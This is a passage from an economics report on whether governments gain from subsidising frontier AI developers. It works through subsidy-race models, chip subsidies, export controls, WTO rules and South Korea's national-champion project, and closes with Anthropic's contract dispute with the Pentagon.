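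Frontier AI companies had few spare chips. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing that it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. A company paying this premium probably has more customers than its regular supply can serve. A competitor in the same position has little reason to undercut its prices.

In late 2026, capacity seems to have mattered more than price at the frontier, but less than price behind it. This could change when the data centres now on order open. If they provide more computing than customers want, developers that must pay for it anyway will cut prices to attract more use. A subsidy that looked sensible during the shortage could then fund a price war.

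Even when firms compete on capacity, a subsidy helps the government that provides it only if the foreign rival builds less than it otherwise would. So far there is little sign of this, and supporters of a subsidy have no example to cite. OpenAI had computing commitments of $1.4 trillion when its revenue was running at $20 billion a year, according to 许, and Anthropic went on to commit $895 billion. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was undeterred, since both companies expected the market to grow enormously and Anthropic might have committed even more without OpenAI's plans.

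### Who owns the profits?

Cloud and chip companies own parts of the developers that buy from them. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon also offers Anthropic credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had also agreed to pay Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, which Microsoft receives even when OpenAI makes a loss.

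These ties make it hard to tell how much profit the industry earns. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends it all renting the company's servers. If the servers cost $3 billion to run, the cloud company reports a profit of $2 billion, although no outside customer has paid anything. The profit is real only if the developer's shares turn out to be worth what the cloud company paid for them.

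AI developers' ties to cloud companies may also weaken competition. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. A cloud company that owns part of a competitor and takes a share of its sales has less reason to undercut it. That could raise the industry's rents, but a developer subsidised by a government would keep less of them.

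Some of the owners of frontier AI companies are foreign. Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Investors abroad can also now buy Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq. In the Brander–Spencer example, a foreign stake of a tenth was enough to cancel the country's gain from the $3 subsidy.

Lenders have a claim on the profits too. The Bank of England has warned in its Financial Stability Report that borrowing for AI is adding to risks in the financial system. If the expected profits don't materialize, a government that has subsidized a developer could lose that money at the same time as the country's banks and pension funds are losing money on the industry.

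### Which governments could gain?

The case for profit shifting is strongest for the United States. Few companies can afford to develop frontier models, the leading ones are American, and so is the most profitable chip designer. But only profits on foreign sales enrich the country as a whole, since high prices paid by American customers just move money between Americans. The American developers also compete with one another, so subsidizing all of them could lower the prices they charge abroad. Private investors have been so willing to fund them that public money might change very little.

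For a country that imports its chips and has no leading developer, the case for supporting one fails on present evidence. A developer there would start with higher costs than its rivals, which, as Brander pointed out, makes a firm less attractive to support. OpenAI had $10 billion of sales in a quarter and lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. According to 许, some of SemiAnalysis's analysts think that a developer without the best model will have to accept a smaller market share and a lower margin, though others expect long contracts and established sales teams to protect OpenAI.

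A government can capture large profits from frontier AI only if developers acquire market power, which they may or may not do. If two or three developers keep their margins while research spending grows more slowly than sales, the rents could be enormous, and a government that had secured one of those places would gain a great deal. If new developers keep entering or followers stay only a few months behind, most of the benefit will go to customers, including those in countries that paid no subsidy.

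### Reasons other than profit

Governments can have good reasons to support AI even where there is no rent. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021) call a technology or resource strategic if it deserves attention from the highest levels of a state. They argue that it qualifies only if it is important, it has effects on others that companies or armed forces would neglect on their own, and those effects help one country relative to its rivals. Rice is important, but a country that can buy it from dozens of suppliers has little reason to treat it as strategic.

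They describe three kinds of neglected effect. The cumulative kind is closest to strategic trade theory: high barriers to entry and growing experience protect whoever leads, as with jet engines. The infrastructure kind comes from technologies such as railways, which raise productivity in many other industries. In the dependency kind, a foreign supplier could cut off something that has few substitutes, and private companies prepare too little for this because they bear only part of the cost.

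Knowledge spillovers and wider productivity belong mainly to the infrastructure kind. They are a good argument for helping domestic companies use AI, but a weaker one for owning a developer, because a hospital or factory can get most of the benefit from a foreign model. The argument for a domestic developer is stronger if its researchers pass on knowledge that would otherwise stay abroad. Researchers do move between developers, but they also move between countries, so the knowledge they carry can leave too.

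Military use is important and plainly rivalrous, but that is not in itself a reason for a government to subsidise a developer's commercial sales, since a defence ministry can pay for the models it needs. A subsidy makes more sense if the armed forces need a supplier that no foreign government controls and their orders are too small to keep one in business.

The fear of being cut off is reasonable. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend that the United States make access to its AI technology depend on alignment with US national security interests. If losing access to foreign models would cost a country $50 billion, and the chance of this is 2 per cent a year, the country should be willing to pay up to $1 billion a year to remove the danger, even if its developer never earns a profit. It should be willing to pay more if it is especially averse to the risk.

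But $1 billion a year is far too little to keep a company at the frontier. It might pay for enough domestic computing to run the best open-weight models, which no foreign supplier can withdraw once the country has downloaded them. The country would be a few months behind the frontier when the cut-off came and would fall further behind afterwards. It would also need imported chips to expand its computing, so a government worried mainly about dependence may get more protection from a stock of chips than from its own developer.

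## What happens when several governments subsidise at once?

In the earlier example, a $3 subsidy gained the home country $2 million because the foreign government did nothing. But the foreign government can subsidise its own firm for the same reason. Both countries then end up poorer than if neither had subsidised, although the firms' customers pay lower prices.

### The two-government game

Take the same two firms, selling to a third country. When they make Q million units between them, the price is 12 − Q dollars above unit cost. The home government now pays s dollars a unit and the foreign government pays s*. Home output becomes

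x = (12 + 2s − s*)/3

and the margin between price and unit cost is (12 − s − s*)/3, so the home country nets

W = (12 + 2s − s*)(12 − s − s*)/9

For any given foreign subsidy s* per unit, the home firm's profit minus the cost of its subsidy is largest when the home subsidy is s = (12 − s*)/4. The best home subsidy is $3 per unit if the foreign government pays nothing, as before, and $2.25 if it pays $3. Each government's subsidy is the best reply to the other's only when both pay $2.40. Each firm then makes 4.8 million units and earns $23.04 million. Taxpayers provide half of that, so each country nets $11.52 million, compared with $16 million without subsidies.

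The next table shows each country's net gain, in millions of dollars, if each government can pay either nothing or $2.40. The home country's gain comes first, then the foreign country's.

| | Foreign government pays nothing | Foreign government pays $2.40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Home government pays nothing** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Home government pays $2.40** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

Each country earns more by subsidising, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Brander and Spencer call this a prisoner's dilemma between governments that intervene in the same industry. A government that stops on its own loses another $1.28 million. If both agree to stop, each gains $4.48 million, but each can then gain more by breaking the agreement.

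The two countries could do better still by agreeing to tax their exports at $3 a unit. Total output would fall to the 6 million units a monopolist would choose, and each country would net $18 million. But buyers would pay the monopoly price, so the best policy for the producing countries is not the best for everyone.

### What buyers gain

Buyers' surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, which here comes to Q²/2. The subsidies raise total sales from 8 million units to 9.6 million and lower the price by $1.60.

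| $ million | No subsidies | Both governments pay $2.40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing countries' net gain | 32.00 | 23.04 | −8.96 |
| Buyers' surplus | 32.00 | 46.08 | +14.08 |
| Total | 64.00 | 69.12 | +5.12 |

The total rises because the two firms would otherwise use their market power to hold back output and keep the price up. Each extra unit is worth more to buyers than it costs to make until output reaches 12 million, where the total would be $72 million. Subsidies move output part of the way to that level, so the common claim that subsidy races waste everything is too strong.

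The gain is easily lost, though. If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy $1.17, the lowest estimate Brander cites, financing these subsidies costs an extra $3.9 million and leaves a gain of $1.2 million. At $1.22, the gain disappears unless the governments pay smaller subsidies. The world also loses if each additional unit does more than $3.20 of harm to other people.

The result also depends on where the buyers live. If they all lived in the two producing countries, those countries would together gain the $5.12 million. American developers have many customers at home, so a subsidy race in AI may cost the United States less than the example suggests.

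### Subsidies that add little output

Buyers gain only if the subsidies lead firms to produce more of what they want. Suppose instead that two governments fund rival research programmes, and that the first country to succeed will earn $10 billion in foreign profits. Each country's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each government will then spend $2.5 billion, the point at which another dollar of spending adds one dollar to its expected winnings. Each has an even chance of winning, the same as if both had spent a tenth as much. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and five governments would spend four-fifths of it.

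A second subsidised programme can still be useful, because rival teams can try different methods and one may succeed where the other fails. The second subsidy is most wasteful when both teams take the same approach and keep their results secret.

Subsidies that bid up the price of scarce inputs, by contrast, transfer money from taxpayers to the suppliers of those inputs. When every government helps its developers buy from a fixed supply of chips, the chip makers collect the money, as in the earlier example of a $5,000 subsidy. Researchers collect it when governments compete for staff. The world as a whole loses only the cost of raising the tax, and high prices may also lead to more chip factories and more trained researchers.

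A subsidy wastes resources if it moves production to a more expensive place. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a European Commission report that electricity can cost two or three times as much in the European Union (EU) as in the United States or China. If this gap reflects the real cost of supplying power, a data centre that uses $100 million of electricity a year in the United States would take at least $100 million more in resources each year to power in the EU. Europeans may think control over their own computing is worth the extra cost, but paying it will not lower their developers' costs.

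### What governments spend

So far governments have spent much more on chip manufacturing than on AI models. The table lists some of the main programmes and leaves out private investment. The American chip figures come from *Semiconductors* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, and from the OECD's *The US CHIPS and Science Act*. Stanford HAI compiled the figure for AI grants. The Chinese total is from Martín Espejo's *Subsidising the Chokepoint* (2026), the European one from McNeil, and the Canadian one from Stan's *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (2026).

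| Government | Programme | Public money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CHIPS Act, 2022 | $39bn for factories and equipment, $11bn for research | Chips |
| United States | Investment tax credit, 2022 | $24.3bn over ten years (estimate) | Chips |
| United States | Federal AI grants, 2013–24 | $15.9bn | Mostly scientific and medical research |
| China | "Big Fund", 2014–24 | ¥687bn (about $98bn) | Chips |
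| European Union | AI gigafactories, July 2026 | €10bn ($11.4bn) | AI computing |
| Canada | AI Compute Access Fund, November 2026 | C$1bn | AI computing |

The cost estimate for the American tax credit is out of date because it assumes the original rate of 25 per cent. The rate is now 35 per cent for factories whose construction begins before 31 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. At that rate, the credit would cost about $34 billion for the same amount of building. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, Michel (2026) argues that the credit also subsidises data centres and that Congress should let it expire.

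China's total support for chips is larger than the Big Fund but hard to measure, partly because much of it takes the form of tax breaks. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, estimates it at €87 billion to €140 billion for 2014–24. Tom's Hardware's *China spending 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* gives an industry estimate for 2014 to 2023 of $55 billion for South Korea, $47 billion for the EU, $17.5 billion for Japan and $16 billion for Taiwan. The ratio in the title leaves out most CHIPS Act money, which came later and narrows the gap between China and the United States, but it also leaves out the Big Fund's third and largest phase, which widens it.

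Governments also provide support in different ways. The 525 large industrial firms in an OECD (2026) database received $108 billion in grants, tax relief and below-market loans in 2024. According to the OECD, Chinese firms rely heavily on grants and below-market loans, while American, Japanese and Korean firms benefit mainly from tax relief and European firms mainly from grants. Subsidies to chip makers worldwide averaged just over 2 per cent of revenue between 2005 and 2024, but those to Chinese chip makers reached nearly 10 per cent in 2021 and 2022.

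The database does not yet count government purchases of shares, though they are central to the Gulf states' approach. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX has bought shares in OpenAI. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, says public funding in the United Arab Emirates is meant to promote economic growth, national security and digital sovereignty. A share purchase is a subsidy only if the government pays more than private investors do or accepts worse terms. Since the terms are seldom public, any total for the Gulf would mix subsidies with ordinary investments. The United States has begun to take shares too. In July 2026 its Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million in return for equity, according to Global Trade Alert's *CHIPS Act funding for seven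 compute supply chain companies* (2026).

Public support for AI computing is small compared with private spending. The European Commission hopes its €10 billion will attract another €20 billion from companies, enough for seven sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million older H100 chips at the end of 2025. The five largest American technology companies may invest about 58 times the EU's contribution in 2026. Canada's fund is smaller than the EU's, but it pays more when companies use computing owned and run in Canada. The United States offers land as well as money. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres and speed up permits.

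Official announcements often fail to distinguish public from private money. The White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) credits the president with the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC's expansion in Arizona, but the company is paying for most of it. Even public money that has been pledged may never be spent. Martín Espejo recounts that Germany promised nearly €10 billion towards Intel's €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, which the company cancelled in July 2025.

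### How subsidies affect other countries

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026) estimated how much one country's subsidies reduce other countries' exports. Few governments publish full records of their subsidies, so the researchers calculated the typical value of a subsidy measure from 2023–24 data and applied it to counts of measures in earlier years. By this estimate, subsidies to goods industries between 2015 and 2023 averaged 1.8 per cent of value added in China, 1.3 per cent in the United States and 0.6 per cent in the EU. In advanced-technology industries, the worldwide rate rose from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent.

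They then entered these changes into a model of world trade in which an industry becomes more productive as it grows. If China alone had changed its subsidies, its exports from advanced industries would eventually have risen by 12 per cent, and American and European exports from the same industries would have fallen by about 2 per cent. If America or Europe alone had changed its subsidies, its own exports would have risen by only about 2 per cent. With every country's subsidies included, China's share of world electronics exports rises from 39 to 45 per cent.

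Increasing returns account for much of the rise in China's exports from advanced industries when every country subsidises. When Rotunno and colleagues removed them from the model, these exports rose by only 5 per cent. With a higher set of estimates for their strength, the rise was more than 40 per cent. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

In the main version of the model, the subsidies raise real wages but cost taxpayers more than the gain, so world income falls. Adding the American and Chinese tariffs in force by March 2026 brings the loss to 0.3 per cent. The result differs from the two-firm example, where the total rose, because the IMF model assumes perfect competition. Its firms have no market power and do not hold back output, so subsidies help only in industries that become more productive as they grow, and governments put much of their money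 into other industries. Frontier AI has few developers and high margins on inference, so it is closer to the two-firm example, at least when there are enough chips to expand output. The IMF estimates also leave out tax relief and cheap loans, and set subsidies to services at zero. They are better evidence about chips and servers than about AI models.

The OECD linked subsidies to about 22 per cent of the market share that growing firms gained over two decades, and to 60 per cent for Chinese firms. The subsidies did not significantly improve productivity or profitability. This fits poorly with the theory of profit shifting, because a government captures no rent if its subsidies raise firms' sales but not their profits.

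Researchers at CF40, a Chinese think tank, dispute the OECD's account, according to Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. Martín Espejo cites studies of Chinese clean energy that partly support them. These studies found that rapid manufacturing growth and competition among hundreds of firms lowered costs more than subsidies did. Heavy state funding achieved much less in chips, where those conditions were missing.

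### Raising a rival's costs

A government can also help its own firm by raising a foreign firm's production costs. Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) openly recommend this in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, arguing that the United States must slow China's progress as well as improve its own competitiveness.

Export controls do this by denying the foreign firm its best inputs. Suppose the home government pays no subsidy, but its controls add $3 to the foreign firm's unit cost. Home output rises to 5 million units and foreign output falls to 2 million. The next table compares the results with those of the $3 subsidy, in millions of dollars.

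| | No policy | $3 subsidy to home firm | $3 added to foreign firm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country's net gain | 16 | 18 | 25 |
| Foreign firm's profit | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Buyers' surplus | 32 | 40.5 | 24.5 |
| Total | 64 | 67.5 | 53.5 |

The controls cost taxpayers nothing and benefit the home country far more than the subsidy does. But the foreign firm and the buyers lose more than twice as much as the home country gains. The home country's suppliers may lose as well. If a domestic chip maker had been earning $8 million from sales to the foreign firm, losing those sales would cancel nearly all of the $9 million gain.

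In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The CHIPS Act also bars companies that accept its money from expanding chip production in China for ten years, with limited exceptions. But American policy has not consistently favoured restriction. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a broader rule covering advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. An order that year promoted exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, to partner countries. The order fits the Brander–Spencer model well, since it helps domestic firms win customers in third countries.

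The controls seem to have hurt Chinese chip making more than Chinese AI models. In *The Power of Innovation*, Kennedy (2026) calls China's chip drive a "disruptive failure" at the leading edge, according to Tom's Hardware. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the public frontier when Moonshot released its weights in November 2026, though the lag might have been shorter without the controls.

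China has responded to the export controls by trying to replace foreign suppliers. It already had a target of making 70 per cent of its own chips by the end of 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. According to an article in American Affairs (2026), producing chip-making equipment at home has since become the government's top industrial priority. The Big Fund's third phase, announced in 2024, was worth ¥344 billion, slightly more than the first two phases together. The timing suggests that this phase was a response to the controls, but China had been subsidising chips for eight years before they began, so some of the money would probably have come anyway.

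The controls also leave Chinese chip makers with less foreign competition at home. In Baldwin and Krugman's study of memory chips, a protected home market allowed a Japanese industry to emerge. If the same happens in China, the United States will have raised China's costs for some years but also created a competitor to Nvidia.

### Can trade rules stop a subsidy race?

Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma would both gain from an enforceable agreement. *Modern industrial policy and the WTO* (Bown, 2023) explains that economists see the World Trade Organization (WTO) mainly as a way for large countries to reach such agreements. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country could seek compensation if a new foreign subsidy reduced the sales it expected to make in the subsidising country. It could also put a tariff on subsidised imports to offset the subsidy.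 But it had no remedy if its firm lost sales in a third country, which is what happens in the Brander–Spencer model.

The WTO's 1995 subsidies agreement filled this gap. It bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods. Governments can challenge many other subsidies that cause serious harm, including lost sales in third countries.

The longest test of these rules was a dispute over commercial aircraft. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit direct government support to 33 per cent of an aircraft's development cost. The United States withdrew in 2004 and complained to the WTO about European loans to Airbus, which the company had to repay only if its aircraft sold. The Europeans complained about tax breaks and research funding for Boeing. The WTO ruled against both sides. In 2019 it authorised the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion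 of European trade a year, and in 2020 it authorised the EU to retaliate against $4 billion of American trade. Both imposed tariffs, then agreed in June 2021 to suspend them for five years.

WTO rules did lead governments to change some subsidies. In 2020 Washington State repealed a tax break for Boeing, and France and Spain amended the terms of their Airbus loans. But by the time the WTO authorised any retaliation, the Airbus A380 and A350 and the Boeing 787 were already in service. WTO remedies do not recover past subsidies, and as Bown explains, retaliation can only restore the balance of trade concessions, not punish. A government could therefore subsidise an aircraft, win the market and face the consequences years later. The case is good evidence that the rules work slowly, but it cannot show how many other subsidies they deterred.

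The rules are even less suited to AI models. Fifteen years passed between the American complaint and the first authorised retaliation, whereas a competitor may overtake a leading model in three months. The 1995 agreement also covers only goods, such as chips and servers. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet is selling a service, and the WTO has no comparable subsidy rules for services. Canada's extra payment for domestic computing would be much easier to challenge if computing were a good.

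Enforcement also depends on knowing what other governments pay. WTO members are supposed to report their subsidies every year, but the OECD found that the share of members reporting nothing rose from 23 per cent in 1995 to 70 per cent in 2025. In the two-government game, each country can gain by secretly breaking an agreement not to subsidise, so governments that cannot see one another's payments have little reason to keep the agreement.

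## What do governments gain and lose by backing a national champion?

A national champion is a firm that a government favours so that the country holds a place in an industry. Champion policy, such as a state investment in one chosen company, differs from general industrial support, such as a research tax credit that any company can claim. South Korea uses both. Its Public Growth Fund, which combines state and private money, will invest more than 10 trillion won ($7.55 billion) in AI-related industries in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). A separate plan would put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a single project to build a frontier model.

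Governments can favour a firm in several ways, and taxpayers do not always bear the cost.

| Tool | What the government does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buys the firm's models for its own offices or armed forces | Taxpayers, if another model was better or cheaper |
| Equity | Buys shares on terms that private investors would refuse | Taxpayers, unless the shares gain enough value |
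| Guaranteed demand | Pays for citizens or companies to use the firm's models | Taxpayers |
| Privileged computing | Provides chips free or below the market price | Taxpayers, and other users when chips are scarce |
| Merger permission | Lets the firm buy competitors | Customers, through higher prices |
| Protection | Taxes or bans foreign models | Customers, through higher prices or worse models |

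Governments can approve a merger or protect a company without budgeting any money, so these forms of support get less scrutiny than a grant of the same value. They can still meet resistance, as in 2019, when the European Commission blocked a merger between the rail businesses of Siemens and Alstom even though the French and German governments wanted a European champion.

### What a champion can provide

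A small budget goes further if one developer gets all of it. In the second half of 2026, South Korea is giving each of three competing teams the use of about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) reports an official estimate of 40 billion won per team, or about $30 million, for six months. By comparison, OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research computing in 2025. According to *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said companies and experts agreed that Korea could not close the gap by dividing its resources.

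A champion can also improve a government's bargaining position. Suppose a ministry values a foreign model at $300 million a year, and a domestic model is worth $220 million to it and would cost $100 million, for a net benefit of $120 million. The ministry will pay the foreign supplier at most $180 million, but it might have paid up to $300 million if it had no alternative. The domestic developer can therefore save the ministry up to $120 million a year without selling it anything, though somebody has to keep the developer in business. An open-weight model of the same quality would give the ministry the same bargaining power.

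Secure access is a stronger reason, since a foreign government cannot order a domestic developer to stop serving its home country. A domestic developer is also fully subject to domestic law, so a regulator can inspect its premises, question its managers and delay its releases anywhere in the world. The regulator can set conditions on a foreign developer's sales in the country, but it has much less control over what that developer trains and uses internally.

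### Choosing a champion in South Korea

In June 2025 South Korea started a competition to develop a model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The science ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages. It eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, and added a start-up, Motif Technologies, in a later selection. In August it eliminated Motif, leaving teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

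Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif had the best model of the four by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It got 47 points, while Upstage's model got 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. The ministry said that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. Artificial Analysis found no evidence that the developers had systematically tuned their models to its tests.

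But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and the first and last teams were 4 points apart on them. User evaluations separated the teams by 5 points. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry marked Motif down for usability. It praised LG for reliability and risk management, and SK Telecom for large-scale commercial use. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores.

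Usability is a sensible criterion for a model that offices and factories will use. But six weeks later, the ministry confirmed a separate project to develop a frontier model, for which raw capability matters more. By then the ministry had dropped Motif, the team with the highest benchmark score, which had not been among its first five choices. A government that picked a single champion in 2025 would probably have missed Motif.

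The 95 per cent target was also hard to plan for, because it rose as the leading models improved. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the same index in October. If the scale had not changed since August, Motif's score was 81 per cent of that and LG's was 53 per cent. The government says that AI advanced faster than it had foreseen, especially after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. Han Dong-hoon, an independent MP, replied that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

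### From competing teams to one project

The frontier project is due to start in March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest would buy training data. More than four-fifths of the public money would therefore go to foreign technology. With private investment, the total could reach 16 trillion won, or about $11.8 billion. At the rate OpenAI was spending on research computing in 2025, that would last about 16 months.

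Ryu considers it unrealistic to match American companies and is aiming for a model close to the best Chinese open-weight ones. Anyone can already download those models, so the project would give Korea little capability it couldn't get for free. It would give Korea experience, and protection in case Chinese developers stop publishing their weights or hide something harmful in them. Those benefits may be worth paying for, but they are different from the benefits of being at the frontier.

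The ministry first considered giving the work to the two finalists of the existing competition. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that he had changed the plan to avoid favouring particular companies (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The ministry now plans an open call and will buy shares instead of making grants. If the state invested 5 trillion of the 16 trillion won on the same terms as other investors, it would own about 31 per cent of the company and receive that share of any profit, whereas a grant would give it no share.

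Opposition member Park Jeong-ha warned that such a large company could give one group a monopoly, and that the government might press businesses to invest in it. Bae said he had not decided whether to create a single company.

State contracts can reduce competition even without a formal merger. In August, Naver Cloud, LG CNS and SK Telecom each planned to bid for a government contract to develop a cybersecurity model. On the last day for applications, Naver Cloud teamed up with LG CNS, and SK Telecom recruited Upstage, leaving two bidders (최, 2026, *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'*). Combining their skills may produce a better model. But SK Telecom and Upstage are also competing for the two final places in the national project, and companies that expect to need each other as partners may compete less hard.

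Some duplication could also remain, because the ministry intends to choose its two finalists in February 2027 and keep supporting them. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that this is worthwhile, because companies and public bodies would probably prefer the frontier model if it succeeds (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae replies that many industries need cheaper, specialised models.

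Korean developers also want customers. The 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone", a service that will offer the public chatbots and other tools based on Korean models (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). Groups led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will run it. After parliament passed the budget on 2 December, industry representatives and academics urged the government to create more early demand (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). Champion policy can grow in this way because a government that has paid for a model comes under pressure to pay for its use.

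### Bailouts and the regulator's conflict of interest

Bae also told parliament that failure of the frontier project could seriously affect the national economy. If investors believe him, they will expect a rescue. Suppose the state has already invested 5 trillion won and the company needs 2 trillion more, with a 25 per cent chance of returning 6 trillion. The expected return is 1.5 trillion, so a private investor would refuse. A minister who has promised success may agree, because refusing would mean admitting that the first 5 trillion is gone. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expect a rescue have less reason to control costs or avoid risky plans.

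France's experience with computers shows how long such support can last. In 1966, after the United States refused to export powerful computers for the French nuclear programme, France created a national computer company, CII. CII merged with Honeywell-Bull a decade later. The state nationalised the Bull group in 1982 and was still putting billions of francs of taxpayers' money into it in the early 1990s. France had good reason to fear being cut off from American computers, but its support never produced a leading computer industry.

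Backing a national champion also creates a conflict of interest for the regulator. South Korea's science ministry is responsible for the frontier project and administers the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and imposes safety duties on the developers of the largest models. If a test found a dangerous flaw shortly before release, the ministry would have to choose between enforcing the law and protecting its own project. Public ownership could make a developer more careful, since the state answers for harm to all its citizens, but officials may be blamed immediately if a model is late and blamed for a dangerous one only if something goes wrong.

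One remedy is to have separate agencies promote the industry and regulate it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Separation is less effective when the whole government has promised that the champion will succeed, because the safety agency still depends on the government for money and appointments.

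### France, China and the United States

France has favoured Mistral, a Paris developer founded in 2023, without a formal competition. Late that year, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Mistral lobbied for the same position, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers and shareholders. The EU adopted binding rules anyway, with lighter duties for most open models. The French government may have acted for Mistral's sake, or it may have believed that the rules would harm all European developers, but a country with a champion has more to lose from strict rules.

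Most of Mistral's money has come from private investors. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML provided €1.3 billion of a €1.7 billion investment round, and the French state investment bank also took part. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models. Political support has helped Europe keep an independent developer, but not one at the frontier. In August 2026 the Korean ministry ranked Motif's model first outside the United States and China, ahead of Mistral's best.

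China's government also chose favourites in 2017, when it gave Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek leading roles in different areas of AI. Alibaba later developed the successful Qwen models, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not yet exist when the government made its choice. Grogan notes that China's strong open-weight models came from several independent institutions, including a hedge fund's research laboratory (DeepSeek) and a company with roots at Tsinghua University (Z.ai, formerly Zhipu). Spreading support across many firms costs more because they duplicate research, but it makes a single bad choice less damaging. It is also harder for a small country, which may have enough researchers for only one or two teams.

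The United States has been more willing to buy shares in chip makers than in AI developers. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion of promised grants and other awards into a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel. The government can now profit if Intel recovers, but it also sets the tariffs and export controls that affect Intel's competitors. American AI developers have needed public money less, but government agencies are also their customers and can use that position to put pressure on them, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

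### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeal court's account of what followed. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. The company refused on 26 February, and on 3 March he declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

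The Pentagon was relying on Claude at the time. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Maven system, which ran on Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours that February. This dependence gave the government a reason to resist Anthropic's restrictions, because a supplier's rules could limit a military operation.

The government argues that a supplier able to influence its model after delivery is a security risk, even without hostile intent. One can also argue on democratic grounds that elected officials and the law, not a company, should decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic replies that the designation punishes it for refusing a contract term. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he denied the company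 the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

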